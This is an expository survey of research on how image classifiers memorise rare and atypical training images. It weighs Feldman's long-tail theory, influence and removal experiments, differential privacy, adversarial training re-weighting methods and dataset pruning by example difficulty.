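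Now suppose that a tenth of all images, taken from the common half, are so peculiar that nothing like them will appear again. The training set contains about 2,000 of these, and memorising them has no benefit. The learner now has 5,679 singletons, each unlike every other training image. If it memorises none of them, it still loses the 16.6 points. To be sure of getting those points, it has to memorise them all, including the 2,000 useless ones. Feldman calls the useful singletons "atypical" and the useless ones "outliers". The theory's central claim is that a learner cannot distinguish them after seeing one example of each.

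### The cost of each image left unfitted

Feldman's main theorem turns this into a bound. For singletons, it states that the expected test error of any learning procedure $A$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(A)\ \ge\ \mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ misclassifies}],$$

where opt is the lowest error any procedure could achieve, and

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}.$$

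Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation picked at random, $n$ is the number of training images, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in training. In the first version of the simplified case, every singleton comes from a subpopulation with frequency $1/n$, so $\tau_1=1/n$. With the one-offs added, only 3,679 of the 5,679 singletons come from such subpopulations. This lowers $\tau_1$ to about $0.65/n$, so fitting a singleton helps less on average but is still worthwhile.

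Feldman uses Zipf's law as a more realistic distribution, in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common subpopulation is proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training images, about 17% of the images are singletons, and each one left unfitted raises the error by at least $0.47/n$. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 points higher.

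Ignoring singletons reduces accuracy substantially only if many subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$. If every subpopulation is either common enough to appear many times or far rarer than $1/n$, nearly all the singletons are outliers, and Feldman proves that ignoring them barely reduces accuracy. Nobody can observe these frequencies directly for a real dataset. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), notes that it is unclear how far theoretical settings in which memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets.

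The bound also covers data in which some labels are wrong. The added error from not fitting a singleton is then multiplied by the margin by which its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other. If 20% of labels are replaced with a random class, that margin is still at least 0.8, so fitting every singleton remains the best policy. The argument does not apply to a clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog", because that image belongs to a large subpopulation and the correct label can be learned from the other cat images. Feldman says that memorising such a label is unnecessary and can be harmful.

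Three assumptions matter for whether the theory describes real networks.

The first assumption is that fitting one image changes the network's predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. A network could in principle fit an image without changing its predictions for similar ones, and then memorisation would bring no benefit. Feldman shows that the assumption holds for nearest-neighbour methods and, under certain conditions, for high-dimensional linear classifiers, and argues that deep networks probably behave similarly.

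The theory also assumes that a singleton provides no clue about whether it is useful. The learner in the model has little information beyond how often each subpopulation has appeared, whereas a real training run produces much more. *APEX* (2026) cites 2021 work by D'souza and colleagues in which valid but atypical examples and noisy ones had distinct learning dynamics. If a method can reliably separate the two, there is no longer a reason to fit useless images, though there is still one to fit those that are rare and correct.

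Finally, subpopulations in Feldman's model do not overlap, so memorising a useless label does not harm predictions for other subpopulations. Feldman acknowledges that this assumption leaves out ambiguous images. The theory therefore gives a reason to fit singletons when doing so does not harm other predictions, but it does not show how to treat ambiguous images, such as a bird that looks like an airplane.

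### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on real data, first checking whether memorised images are useful as a group. Removing the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3, roughly 410,000 images, lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6 points.

The difference is modest, partly because the random selection also contains about a third of the memorised images. Still, if memorised images were mostly noise, removing them should have reduced accuracy less than removing random images did, or even raised it. According to Feldman and Zhang, removing random images probably does less harm because most of them are easy, and the network already learns what they contain from other images.

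Some of the images may be harmful even when their total effect is helpful. Removing an image also removes any general features the network learned from it, so the test does not isolate the effect of memorising its label. Becker and colleagues kept the images and suppressed memorisation directly. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven class sizes, this lowered accuracy for classes with fewer than about 80 training images.

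### Training images that decide single test images

More specifically, the theory predicts that if a memorised image is the only representative of its subpopulation, it should strongly affect the few test images from that subpopulation and hardly any others. To find such cases, Feldman and Zhang selected every pair of a training and a test image with the same label that met their cut-offs of 0.25 for estimated memorisation and 0.15 for estimated influence. Besides CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they included MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with much less variety and about 6,000 training images per class.

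| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images in only one pair | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of the influenced test images depend strongly on just one training image. According to the theory, useful images are hard to distinguish from outliers in this situation. The low count on MNIST also fits the theory, since a dataset with little variety and many examples per class should have few singletons.

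Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and trained new networks. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Test images | Trained on everything | Trained without the high-influence images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 influenced ones | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Removing these memorised images, about 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy by 2.54 points. The 888 influenced test images account for 2.38 of those points, and the other 9,112 account for the remaining 0.16. Accuracy on those 9,112 images fell by less than 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from random variation between runs. The memorised images therefore barely improved accuracy on the rest of the test set, and did not measurably reduce it.

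This is the strongest evidence that particular memorised images help a classifier label particular rare test images correctly. It is weaker evidence about whether such images do harm, because Feldman and Zhang selected training images that had a large positive influence on at least one test image. The group they removed would therefore not have included images that mainly lower accuracy on others.

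Most memorised images are not in any of these pairs. Of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images with scores above 0.25, at least 17,000 do not strongly influence any test image. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) also say in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation, that networks probably memorise all the images in the tail, but that only some of those images significantly affect any test image.

The small test set explains part of this. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/50,000 has an expected 0.2 images in a test set of 10,000, and about 82% of such subpopulations would have none. If each of the 18,099 memorised images represented a subpopulation of that size, the test set should contain about 3,600 images from those subpopulations, but Feldman and Zhang found 888. The shortfall is large enough that many of the memorised labels could be useless, though some of it must come from influences below the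 0.15 cut-off and from subpopulations rarer than 1/50,000.

### The near-duplicate objection

Some of these pairs may be near-copies. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched the CIFAR datasets for test images nearly identical to training images. They trained a small network, used its features to find the closest training image to each test image, and had a person inspect the pairs in order of distance until 20 in a row were clearly different. They counted exact copies, differently processed versions of the same photograph, and different photographs that are very hard to tell apart.

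Barz and Denzler found duplicates in the training set for 891 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images and 286 of the CIFAR-10 test images. A ResNet-110 network misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. When they replaced the duplicates with new images, the average error of six networks rose by 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.41 points on CIFAR-10.

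Memorisation helps with a test image that is nearly identical to a training image, but Barz and Denzler point out that such images rarely appear in real applications. If the high-influence pairs were all near-duplicates, Feldman and Zhang's result would reflect a flaw in the benchmark and would not be evidence about rare subpopulations. The number of duplicated test images, 891, is close enough to the number of influenced ones, 888, to raise this concern.

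However, the two groups cannot be the same. An error rate of 2.9% on 891 images is about 26 mistakes, while the networks in Feldman and Zhang's experiment made about 247 mistakes on the influenced images even with the full training set. If both networks have similar error rates, at least about 220 of the 888 influenced images are not duplicates. Many duplicates probably have little influence because they show typical objects, which the network would classify correctly without the training copy.

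Feldman and Zhang raised this problem themselves. They found that pairs with influence above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, and that such pairs are especially prominent in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences they found are below 0.4. The images in those weaker pairs look very similar but usually do not come from the same set of photographs.

The strongest pairs could still account for a large part of the accuracy lost. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell by 26.76 points on average, or about 238 correct answers, which is 0.23 for each of the 1,015 pairs. If the effects of the pairs add up, and the 80% of pairs below 0.4 each contribute at least the minimum of 0.15, those weaker pairs account for at least half of the loss. Near-duplicates therefore exaggerate the benefit on CIFAR-100, possibly by a lot, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

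Near-duplicates within the training set have the opposite effect. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that they can make an image's influence on itself a poor measure of memorisation. If two nearly identical training images represent a rare subpopulation, leaving one out makes little difference to how the model classifies it, because the other remains. Both images then receive low scores, so Feldman and Zhang's selection is likely to miss them.

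### What happens when training limits memorisation

Differential privacy provides another kind of evidence. It protects the people whose data is in the training set by mathematically guaranteeing that changing one example can alter the result of training only slightly. Two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values give more privacy. Feldman shows that under this guarantee no memorisation score can exceed $e^{\epsilon}-1+\delta$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the limit is about 0.11.

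Feldman cites results from Papernot and colleagues in which models trained with privacy reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, while the same models trained without it reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Feldman also cites Carlini and colleagues, who found that the images a private network gets wrong are mostly outliers or atypical.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, analysed why this happens. The usual private training method modifies SGD by shortening any single image's gradient that exceeds a fixed length $C$ and adding random noise to every update. For a two-layer convolutional network, they proved that this method gives a significantly larger test error on long-tailed images than on the data as a whole, and their experiments with small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported this result.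 The shortening weakens the updates through which a network memorises an image, and the noise disturbs what it has memorised. Common patterns are affected less because many images push the weights in the same direction.

Private training is only an indirect test of the long-tail theory, because the added noise makes every weak pattern harder to learn, whether or not learning it requires memorisation. The comparison does show that private training reduces accuracy more on rare images than on common ones.

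Feldman calculates that limiting memorisation could raise error more for some groups in a dataset than for others. In the example, the learner's memorisation scores cannot exceed 0.5, and two groups each have ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations following Zipf's law. The limit adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the group with 50,000 training images and about 3.5 points for the group with 10,000.

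### Memorised parts in new combinations

In the long-tail theory, a memorised image helps only with test images from its own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that the benefit can extend further. If a network can combine what it has learned about separate parts, it may be able to handle an input containing two rare things after seeing each only once, even though no training example resembles that input.

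They prove this for a linear model, in which each example contains a few features and its label is the sum of their values plus some noise. Suppose many examples have established that two common features have values 2 and 3. One training example contains both of them and a rare feature $a$, and its label is 9, so the value of $a$ must be 4. Another contains the first common feature and a rare feature $b$, and its label is 7, so the value of $b$ must be 5. The model can now predict 9 for an example containing only $a$ and $b$, a combination absent from the training data.

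This works because most training examples contain at most one rare feature. If $a$ and $b$ had appeared only once, in the same example, it would have been impossible to tell how much each contributed to the label. Noise in the labels also causes errors in the estimated values. Zhou and colleagues show that when each of $t$ rare features appears in exactly one training example, the expected squared error on a combination of them is at most about $\sigma^2 t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

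They then tested the idea with networks. Each input was a stack of three small handwritten images, and the network had to predict the sum of their three labels. Nearly all the images were MNIST digits. They added ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, and assigned them the labels 0 to 9. Each character appeared in exactly one of the 40,003 training inputs. Every test input contained two of these characters and one digit. Combining each of the 45 possible pairs of characters with each of 500 digits gave 22,500 test inputs.

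Three of the networks applied a ResNet-18 to each image separately, then combined the results by addition, with a linear layer, or with a small two-layer network. A fourth, called "cross-channel", processed the three images together from the first layer. Zhou and colleagues trained each network without weight decay, so that it memorised the training set, and again with strong weight decay of 0.5 to discourage memorisation. The table gives the mean squared error on the test inputs.

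| Network | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.176 | 2.874 |
| Linear layer | 0.166 | 1.554 |
| Two-layer network | 0.135 | 0.645 |
| Cross-channel | 22.967 | 23.651 |

The network that adds its outputs has a typical error of about 0.4 without weight decay and 1.7 with it. The cross-channel network is off by nearly 5 in both cases, although it also fitted its training set closely. The network's structure therefore determined whether it could reuse what it had memorised.

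The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about image classifiers. First, the test inputs contained the same ten Omniglot images that the networks had trained on, so only the combinations were new, and the networks never had to recognise a fresh drawing of a rare character. Second, strong weight decay restricts everything a network learns, and the reported training loss cannot show whether the networks forgot the rare characters specifically. Ten inputs among 40,003 hardly affect the average, because a squared error of 20 on each would raise it by only 0.005.

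In a companion experiment, Zhou and colleagues made 9 the rarest digit and tested on inputs containing an image of a 9 that was not in the training set. For networks that process images separately, error fell as the number of 9s in training rose from 100 to 550. But a network can learn what a 9 looks like from hundreds of examples, so this result depends much less on memorising any single image.

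The task also makes composition unusually easy, because the correct answer is a sum and each part is a separate image. Photographs are not already divided into parts, and their labels are seldom sums of those parts. Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can damage composition when a rare feature is mislabelled or coincides by chance with an unrelated one, because the network then repeats the error in every new combination that includes the rare feature.

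## The case for down-weighting: atypical images that resemble another class

An image that resembles another class violates Feldman's assumption that subpopulations do not overlap. Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training on such images lowers accuracy on typical ones, and that the atypical images should get less weight for as long as the network misclassifies them.

### How a plate that looks like an apple could do harm

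One example is a CIFAR-100 plate that looks very much like an apple. It has features that the network has learned from other images to associate with "apple", and few of the features that other plates share. But it is labelled "plate", so its loss stays high until the network predicts "plate". According to the feature-mixing hypothesis, the network can lower this loss by counting apple-like features towards "plate". This moves its internal representations of the two classes closer together, which makes ordinary apples easier to confuse with ordinary plates.

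The network could instead learn to associate the label with a small detail found only in that photograph, without changing how it uses the apple-like features. Adversarial training makes this harder because an attack can erase a small detail. This may be why Xu and colleagues did not find the same harm in ordinary training.

In the toy model of birds and airplanes, a typical bird is the unit vector $u$, and the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer on it has length $w\cdot u/\lVert w\rVert$. If the classifier only has to fit typical images, $w$ can point along $u$, which makes this length 1, the largest possible value.

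Once the odd bird from earlier, $-0.5u+0.866v$, is added, the classifier that keeps both kinds of bird as far as possible from the boundary is $w=u+1.732v$. It gives both a margin of 1, but $w$ has length 2, so an attacker can now make it misclassify a typical bird with a change of length 0.5, half the length needed before the odd bird was added.

An odd image at right angles to $u$, which resembles neither class, also reduces the distance, but by less, from 1 to 0.71. In this model, then, resemblance to another class makes the damage worse but is not its only source. Every unaltered typical bird is still classified correctly, so the model cannot explain a loss of clean accuracy.

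### Adversarial training with and without atypical images

Xu and colleagues tested their claim on CIFAR-100 by adversarially training networks on the typical training images plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. The table compares how the networks trained with none and all of the atypical images did on typical test images.

| Atypical training images | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Distance between classes |
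|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% | 0.66 |
| All | 85% | 44% | 0.59 |

The error on unaltered typical images nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%, when the training set included the atypical images. Memorising them raised clean accuracy on atypical test images, as the long-tail theory predicts, but hardly improved adversarial accuracy on those images. A user who cares mainly about resistance to attack therefore gains little to offset the loss on typical images.

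The last column is meant to show feature mixing directly by comparing the directions of the network's internal representations of different classes. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and cosine distance is one minus the similarity. The paper gives the formula for similarity but describes the numbers as distances.

The result's meaning depends on whether the reported numbers are distances or similarities. If they are distances, similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.41 and the classes moved closer together, with the angle between them falling from about 70 degrees to about 66. If they are similarities, the classes moved apart, which contradicts the hypothesis. The simplest explanation is that the numbers are distances and the formula is missing a "one minus", but the evidence for feature mixing depends on that explanation being correct.

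Even if the figure is read as a distance, the change is small, and it summarizes all 4,950 pairs of classes in the dataset. The hypothesis is about particular pairs, such as plates and apples, where atypical images of one class resemble the other. A shift concentrated in those pairs would be much better evidence than all the classes moving slightly closer together, which might happen when a network fits hard images of any kind.

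### Whether the removal experiment shows harm

Xu and colleagues' choice of test images favours their result. In selecting typical test images, they excluded those that atypical training images influence. The excluded images benefit most when a network memorises atypical training images, so the remaining ones are much better suited to showing harm than benefit. The exclusion could not have produced the seven-point fall by itself, because leaving out the images that gain does not make the others worse. But the result shows only the harm, and the net effect has to be measured on a whole test set.

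Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that net effect for CIFAR-10 in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and removed the 10,000 hardest from adversarial training. Adversarial accuracy on the full test set rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered adversarial accuracy to 49.71% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

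Training on these atypical images therefore lowers adversarial accuracy across the whole test set, at least on CIFAR-10, but does not lower overall clean accuracy. If removing them improves accuracy on unaltered typical images there, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the losses on other images outweigh the gain.

Xu and colleagues also did not compare their result with the removal of an equal number of random images. This is a smaller problem than it may seem. A smaller training set normally lowers accuracy, so a random control would probably have made the atypical images look worse. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ran this comparison. They scored each training image by its learning stability, the fraction of epochs in which the network classified the attacked image correctly:

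$$s(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : f(t,x+\delta)=y\}\big|$$

Here $T$ is the number of epochs and $f(t,\cdot)$ is the network at epoch $t$. They then removed growing fractions of the training set, at random or starting with the least stable images, and retrained from scratch each time.

With PGD adversarial training, Dong and colleagues found that removing images at random quickly lowered adversarial accuracy. When they removed the least stable images first, they could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and lose less than one point. A variant called TRADES trains on the unaltered images and adds a penalty when the network's predictions change under attack. Removing the least stable images raised accuracy above that of the full set on all three datasets with TRADES, but only on CIFAR-10 with PGD.

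That last detail matters for Xu and colleagues' claim because they found an eight-point gain on typical images in CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues measured accuracy on all test images, which dilutes a gain confined to typical ones. They also evaluated each network at its best epoch. If the network fits most of the harmful images late in training, stopping at the best epoch already avoids part of the damage, so removing those images helps less.

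An experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that the hardest images contribute little to adversarial resistance. They replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained a network adversarially. Clean accuracy fell, but adversarial accuracy stayed close to that of a network trained on the true labels. When they did the same to the 5,000 easiest images, adversarial accuracy fell too.

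These experiments are good evidence that some hard images lower adversarial accuracy, but they do not show that this happens because the images resemble another class. Each experiment treats the ostriches, the blurred shapes, the apple-like plates and the mislabelled cats as one group. A direct test of feature mixing would compare removing only the images that resemble another class with removing the same number of rare images that resemble none.

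### Benign Adversarial Training

Xu and colleagues' method, Benign Adversarial Training, tries to make that distinction during training. It computes a poisoning score for each image, which is the probability that the current network gives to the most likely wrong class:

$$q(x)=\max_{k\neq y}\,p_k(x)$$

The image's loss is then multiplied by the weight

$$\omega(x)=\begin{cases}e^{-\alpha q(x)} & \text{if the network misclassifies } x,\\ 1 & \text{if it classifies } x \text{ correctly.}\end{cases}$$

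The number $\alpha$ sets how strong the down-weighting is. Suppose the network gives the odd plate a probability of 0.8 for "apple" and 0.1 for "plate". Then $q=0.8$, and the weight is 0.45 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.20 with $\alpha=2$. Suppose also that for an ostrich the network spreads its probability across many classes, with no wrong class above 0.2. The ostrich's weight is then at least 0.82 with $\alpha=1$ and 0.67 with $\alpha=2$, so it keeps most of its effect on training.

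The score thus depends on whether the network is confidently wrong or merely unsure, which a memorisation score does not take into account. Baldock and colleagues' results for held-out birds suggest that this distinction is real. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog" would also get a high score and a low weight, and the low weight is reasonable in that case too.

The weight never reaches zero. Its minimum is $e^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.37 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.14 for $\alpha=2$. Even a down-weighted image can push the network harder than a typical one. As in the toy model, an image's push before weighting is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives its recorded label. For the plate, this is 0.9 before weighting, and 0.40 ($\alpha=1$) or 0.18 ($\alpha=2$) after it. A typical image whose label gets a probability of 0.95 has a push of only 0.05.

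As the typical images' losses shrink, the plate's reduced push can therefore still make the network predict "plate". The plate's weight then jumps back to its full value. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and "apple" has a probability of 0.45, with "plate" slightly lower, the weight is 0.64, and it rises to 1 as soon as "plate" becomes the more probable class. The method delays the fitting of such images but does not prevent it, so how much it protects typical images must depend on how long training continues.

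Lee and colleagues instead propose softening the labels of hard images, so that the target for the recorded class is $1-(1-\lambda)s$, where $s$ is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image. The lower target still applies after the network has classified the image correctly, so training does not push the network to become fully confident about it. On CIFAR-100 with PGD training, this raised adversarial accuracy from 27.36% to 29.33% and left clean accuracy at about 63%. Removing the hardest tenth of the images raised adversarial accuracy to 28.05% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

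Benign Adversarial Training also adds a loss term that penalises the network when images from different classes have similar representations. If fitting the plate image pulls the representations of "plate" and "apple" together, as supposed, this term pushes them apart.

Xu and colleagues compared the full method, Benign Adversarial Training, with four others on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The others were PGD training, TRADES, MART (which emphasises misclassified images) and GAIRAT (which gives more weight to images that an attack can easily push across the boundary between classes). They report that Benign Adversarial Training achieved a better trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy than these baselines. A method with a better trade-off gives up less of one accuracy for a given level of the other, but it need not have the highest value of both.

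The gains come from the weights and the extra loss together. A loss that separates classes could help even if atypical images did no special harm, so the full method's improvement does not measure the effect of down-weighting alone.

The comparison with GAIRAT and MART also depends on the attack used for testing. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues measured an adversarial accuracy of 59.51% for a GAIRAT network under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 52.07% for a network trained with plain PGD. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, GAIRAT fell to 32.34% and the PGD-trained network to 48.12%. MART was also more accurate than TRADES under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD can therefore make a baseline look much more robust than it is, so AutoAttack is the safer basis for ranking these methods. Xu and colleagues give their AutoAttack results in an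 appendix.

A later method offers a somewhat cleaner test of the weights. Zhang, Hong and Zhao (2023), in *Memorization Weights for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, cite Xu and colleagues' finding and down-weight only the attacked versions of atypical images. They give the unaltered versions more weight so that the network can still learn from rare images. Their method stores 2,048 prototypes, points that summarise common regions of the network's internal representations. An image at distance $d$ from its nearest prototype gets the weight $e^{-d/10}$ for its attacked version and $e^{d/10}$ for its unaltered one. At a distance of 5, these weights are 0.61 and 1.65.

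Adding the method to PGD training raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.51% to 53.92% and clean accuracy from 86.07% to 87.03%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the method also adds a loss on unaltered images, which PGD training normally lacks. TRADES already has such a loss, so the weights are the main difference when the method is added to it. Adding the method to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.00% to 55.60% and clean accuracy from 84.37% to 85.07%.

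This is better evidence for down-weighting than the results of Benign Adversarial Training, because no separate loss pushes the classes apart. The extra weight on unaltered images may still account for part of the gain. The weights also don't test feature mixing, because distance from a prototype measures how unusual an image is, not whether it looks like another class.

### Do the classes really move together?

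Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarially trained networks rely less on features shared between classes as they come to fit the hard images. This is the opposite of what we would expect if feature mixing were what makes these networks worse. Wei and colleagues followed adversarial training past its best point into robust overfitting, where adversarial accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images.

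A network's last layer scores each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the products. Wei and colleagues recorded these products for attacked test images, averaged them within each class, and computed the cosine similarity between every two classes. The sum of the positive similarities measures how much the classes rely on the same features. The table shows this sum for CIFAR-10, where ten classes give 90 ordered pairs.

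| Point in training | Adversarial accuracy | Sum of similarities | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 36.9% | 16.7 | 0.19 |
| Best epoch | 47.8% | 25.6 | 0.28 |
| Last epoch | 42.5% | 9.0 | 0.10 |

The network used shared features most when it was most resistant, and it had stopped using many of them by the end of training. Wei and colleagues found a similar drop between the best and last epochs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a vision transformer.

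Wei and colleagues explain this by looking at features that classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels help the network tell an automobile from a bird or a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". Once the loss on automobiles is low, the easiest way to lower it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features that only automobiles have. Training accuracy improves, but the network loses evidence that would have protected it against attacks that try to make it predict one of the other eight classes. Wei and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with three classes, in which giving more weight to shared features makes correct classification under attack more likely, until shared and class-specific features have equal weight.

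This is the strongest challenge to the feature-mixing account, because it suggests that overlap between classes can be a sign of a good network. It does not directly contradict that account, because Xu and colleagues compared networks trained on different images, while Wei and colleagues compared stages of the same training run. Their two measures can also disagree completely.

In an invented example with two classes and two features, a typical apple has feature values (1, 0.8) and a typical plate has (0.8, 1), so their representations have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The last layer scores "apple" as twice the first feature and "plate" as twice the second, which classifies both images correctly. Multiplying each image's features by its class's weights gives (2, 0) for the apple and (0, 2) for the plate. These products have a similarity of zero, so by Wei and colleagues' measure the classes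 share no features, even though their representations are nearly identical. A network could therefore lose its useful shared features while its representations of apples and plates become more similar.

Wheels and apple-like plates are also different kinds of overlap, because wheels are real evidence for both classes that have them, while apple-like features are poor evidence for "plate". Testing the hypothesis requires a measure that separates useful overlap from misleading overlap, and neither study has one. Both studies also rely on correlation, since neither changed the overlap between classes while holding the training images fixed and measured the effect on accuracy.

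Researchers also disagree about which images cause the late decline. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, adversarial accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, while its accuracy on the easiest ones no longer changed. This timing fits Xu and colleagues' account. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed images according to their loss under attack. The decline still occurred when they removed images with a large loss at epoch 100, just before it normally begins, but it disappeared when they removed images with a small loss throughout training.

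An image with a small loss is not necessarily typical, because memorised images have small losses too, so this result does not necessarily mean that easy images caused the decline. Yu and colleagues divided the small-loss images into those that had reached that range before epoch 100 and those that reached it afterwards, and found that the later group caused most of the decline. Some of these may be the images that Lee and colleagues call hard. Removing large-loss images did not help, which is more difficult to reconcile with the down-weighting view. If the images that the network still got badly wrong at epoch 100 were the most harmful, removing them should have prevented at least part of the decline.

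Theory does not settle the question either. Lee and colleagues prove that, in a simple two-class model, adding hard images to adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal ones. Normal images in the model have one feature, $x_0$, that an attack cannot reverse. Hard images lack it and have a memorisation feature instead, which predicts the label reliably only in training. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard images, the trained classifier decides normal images by the sign of

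$$w_0x_0+b,\qquad w_0=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}.$$

More hard images make $w_0$ smaller, so the constant $b$ overrides the useful feature more often. But if $b$ is zero, the sign of $w_0x_0$ is the same for every positive $w_0$, and hard images do no harm. The two classes in the model are equally common and symmetric, so zero is the natural value for $b$. The hard images in this proof also have no feature that points to the wrong class, so the model does not cover the apple-like plate, which has such features.

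## The case for giving hard images more weight

Some researchers would increase the weight of hard images, partly because easy ones are redundant. In the toy model of birds and airplanes, an image's push on the model's weights falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 once the model gives its recorded label a probability of 99%, after which the image contributes almost nothing to training. The other argument is that once a network has memorised the exceptions, it has almost no loss left to reduce, so training stops before the network finds a pattern that would explain both the exceptions and the other images.

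### Easy images are often redundant

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often networks forgot each CIFAR-10 image during training, meaning that they classified it correctly at one check and misclassified it at the next. Five networks with different random starts all learned 15,628 of the images, 31.3% of the training set, without ever forgetting them. On MNIST, where the images vary much less, the share was 91.7%.

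The researchers then removed images, starting with the never-forgotten ones, and trained new networks from scratch on the rest. Removing 30% of CIFAR-10 this way left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly.

Another experiment by Toneva and colleagues helps to explain this. They took 5,000 never-forgotten images and 5,000 that the network had forgotten at least once, and trained a network on the two sets in turn. Its accuracy on the never-forgotten images barely fell while it trained only on the forgettable ones, but its accuracy on the forgettable images fell much more while it trained only on the never-forgotten ones. By training on hard images, a network apparently learns most of what it needs to classify easy ones, but the reverse is not true.

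Toneva and colleagues compare the forgettable images to support vectors, though for a deep network this is only an analogy. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. Only the points nearest that boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies, so removing any other point leaves it unchanged.

Paul and colleagues removed the images with the lowest EL2N scores. They could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. For dropping a quarter of CIFAR-100, their paper reports no loss of accuracy in one place and a loss of one percentage point in another.

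Pruning is also a form of re-weighting, because dropping the easy half raises every remaining image's share of the average loss from $1/n$ to $2/n$. Pruning the easy half of CIFAR-10 therefore doubled the weight of each hard image, and accuracy stayed roughly the same. This is strong evidence that the easy images are redundant, but much weaker evidence that hard images should get more weight than they already do, because doubling their weight should then have clearly raised accuracy.

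The most useful training images are hard, but not the hardest. When Toneva and colleagues removed blocks of 5,000 images, accuracy generally fell more for blocks with more forgetting events, but the loss shrank for the most forgotten block. Paul and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N score and trained on a sliding window of 40% of them. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and more when 10% of the labels were random.

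### Pruning in 2025 and 2026

Later methods try to keep informative hard images without keeping hopeless ones. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, introduced the DUAL score, which multiplies difficulty by uncertainty. For a window of $J$ epochs starting at epoch $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{DUAL}_k(x,y)=(1-\bar p_k)\sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(p_{k+j}(y\mid x)-\bar p_k\big)^2},$$

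where $p_{k+j}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the recorded label at epoch $k+j$ and $\bar p_k$ is its average over the window. The final score is the mean over all windows.

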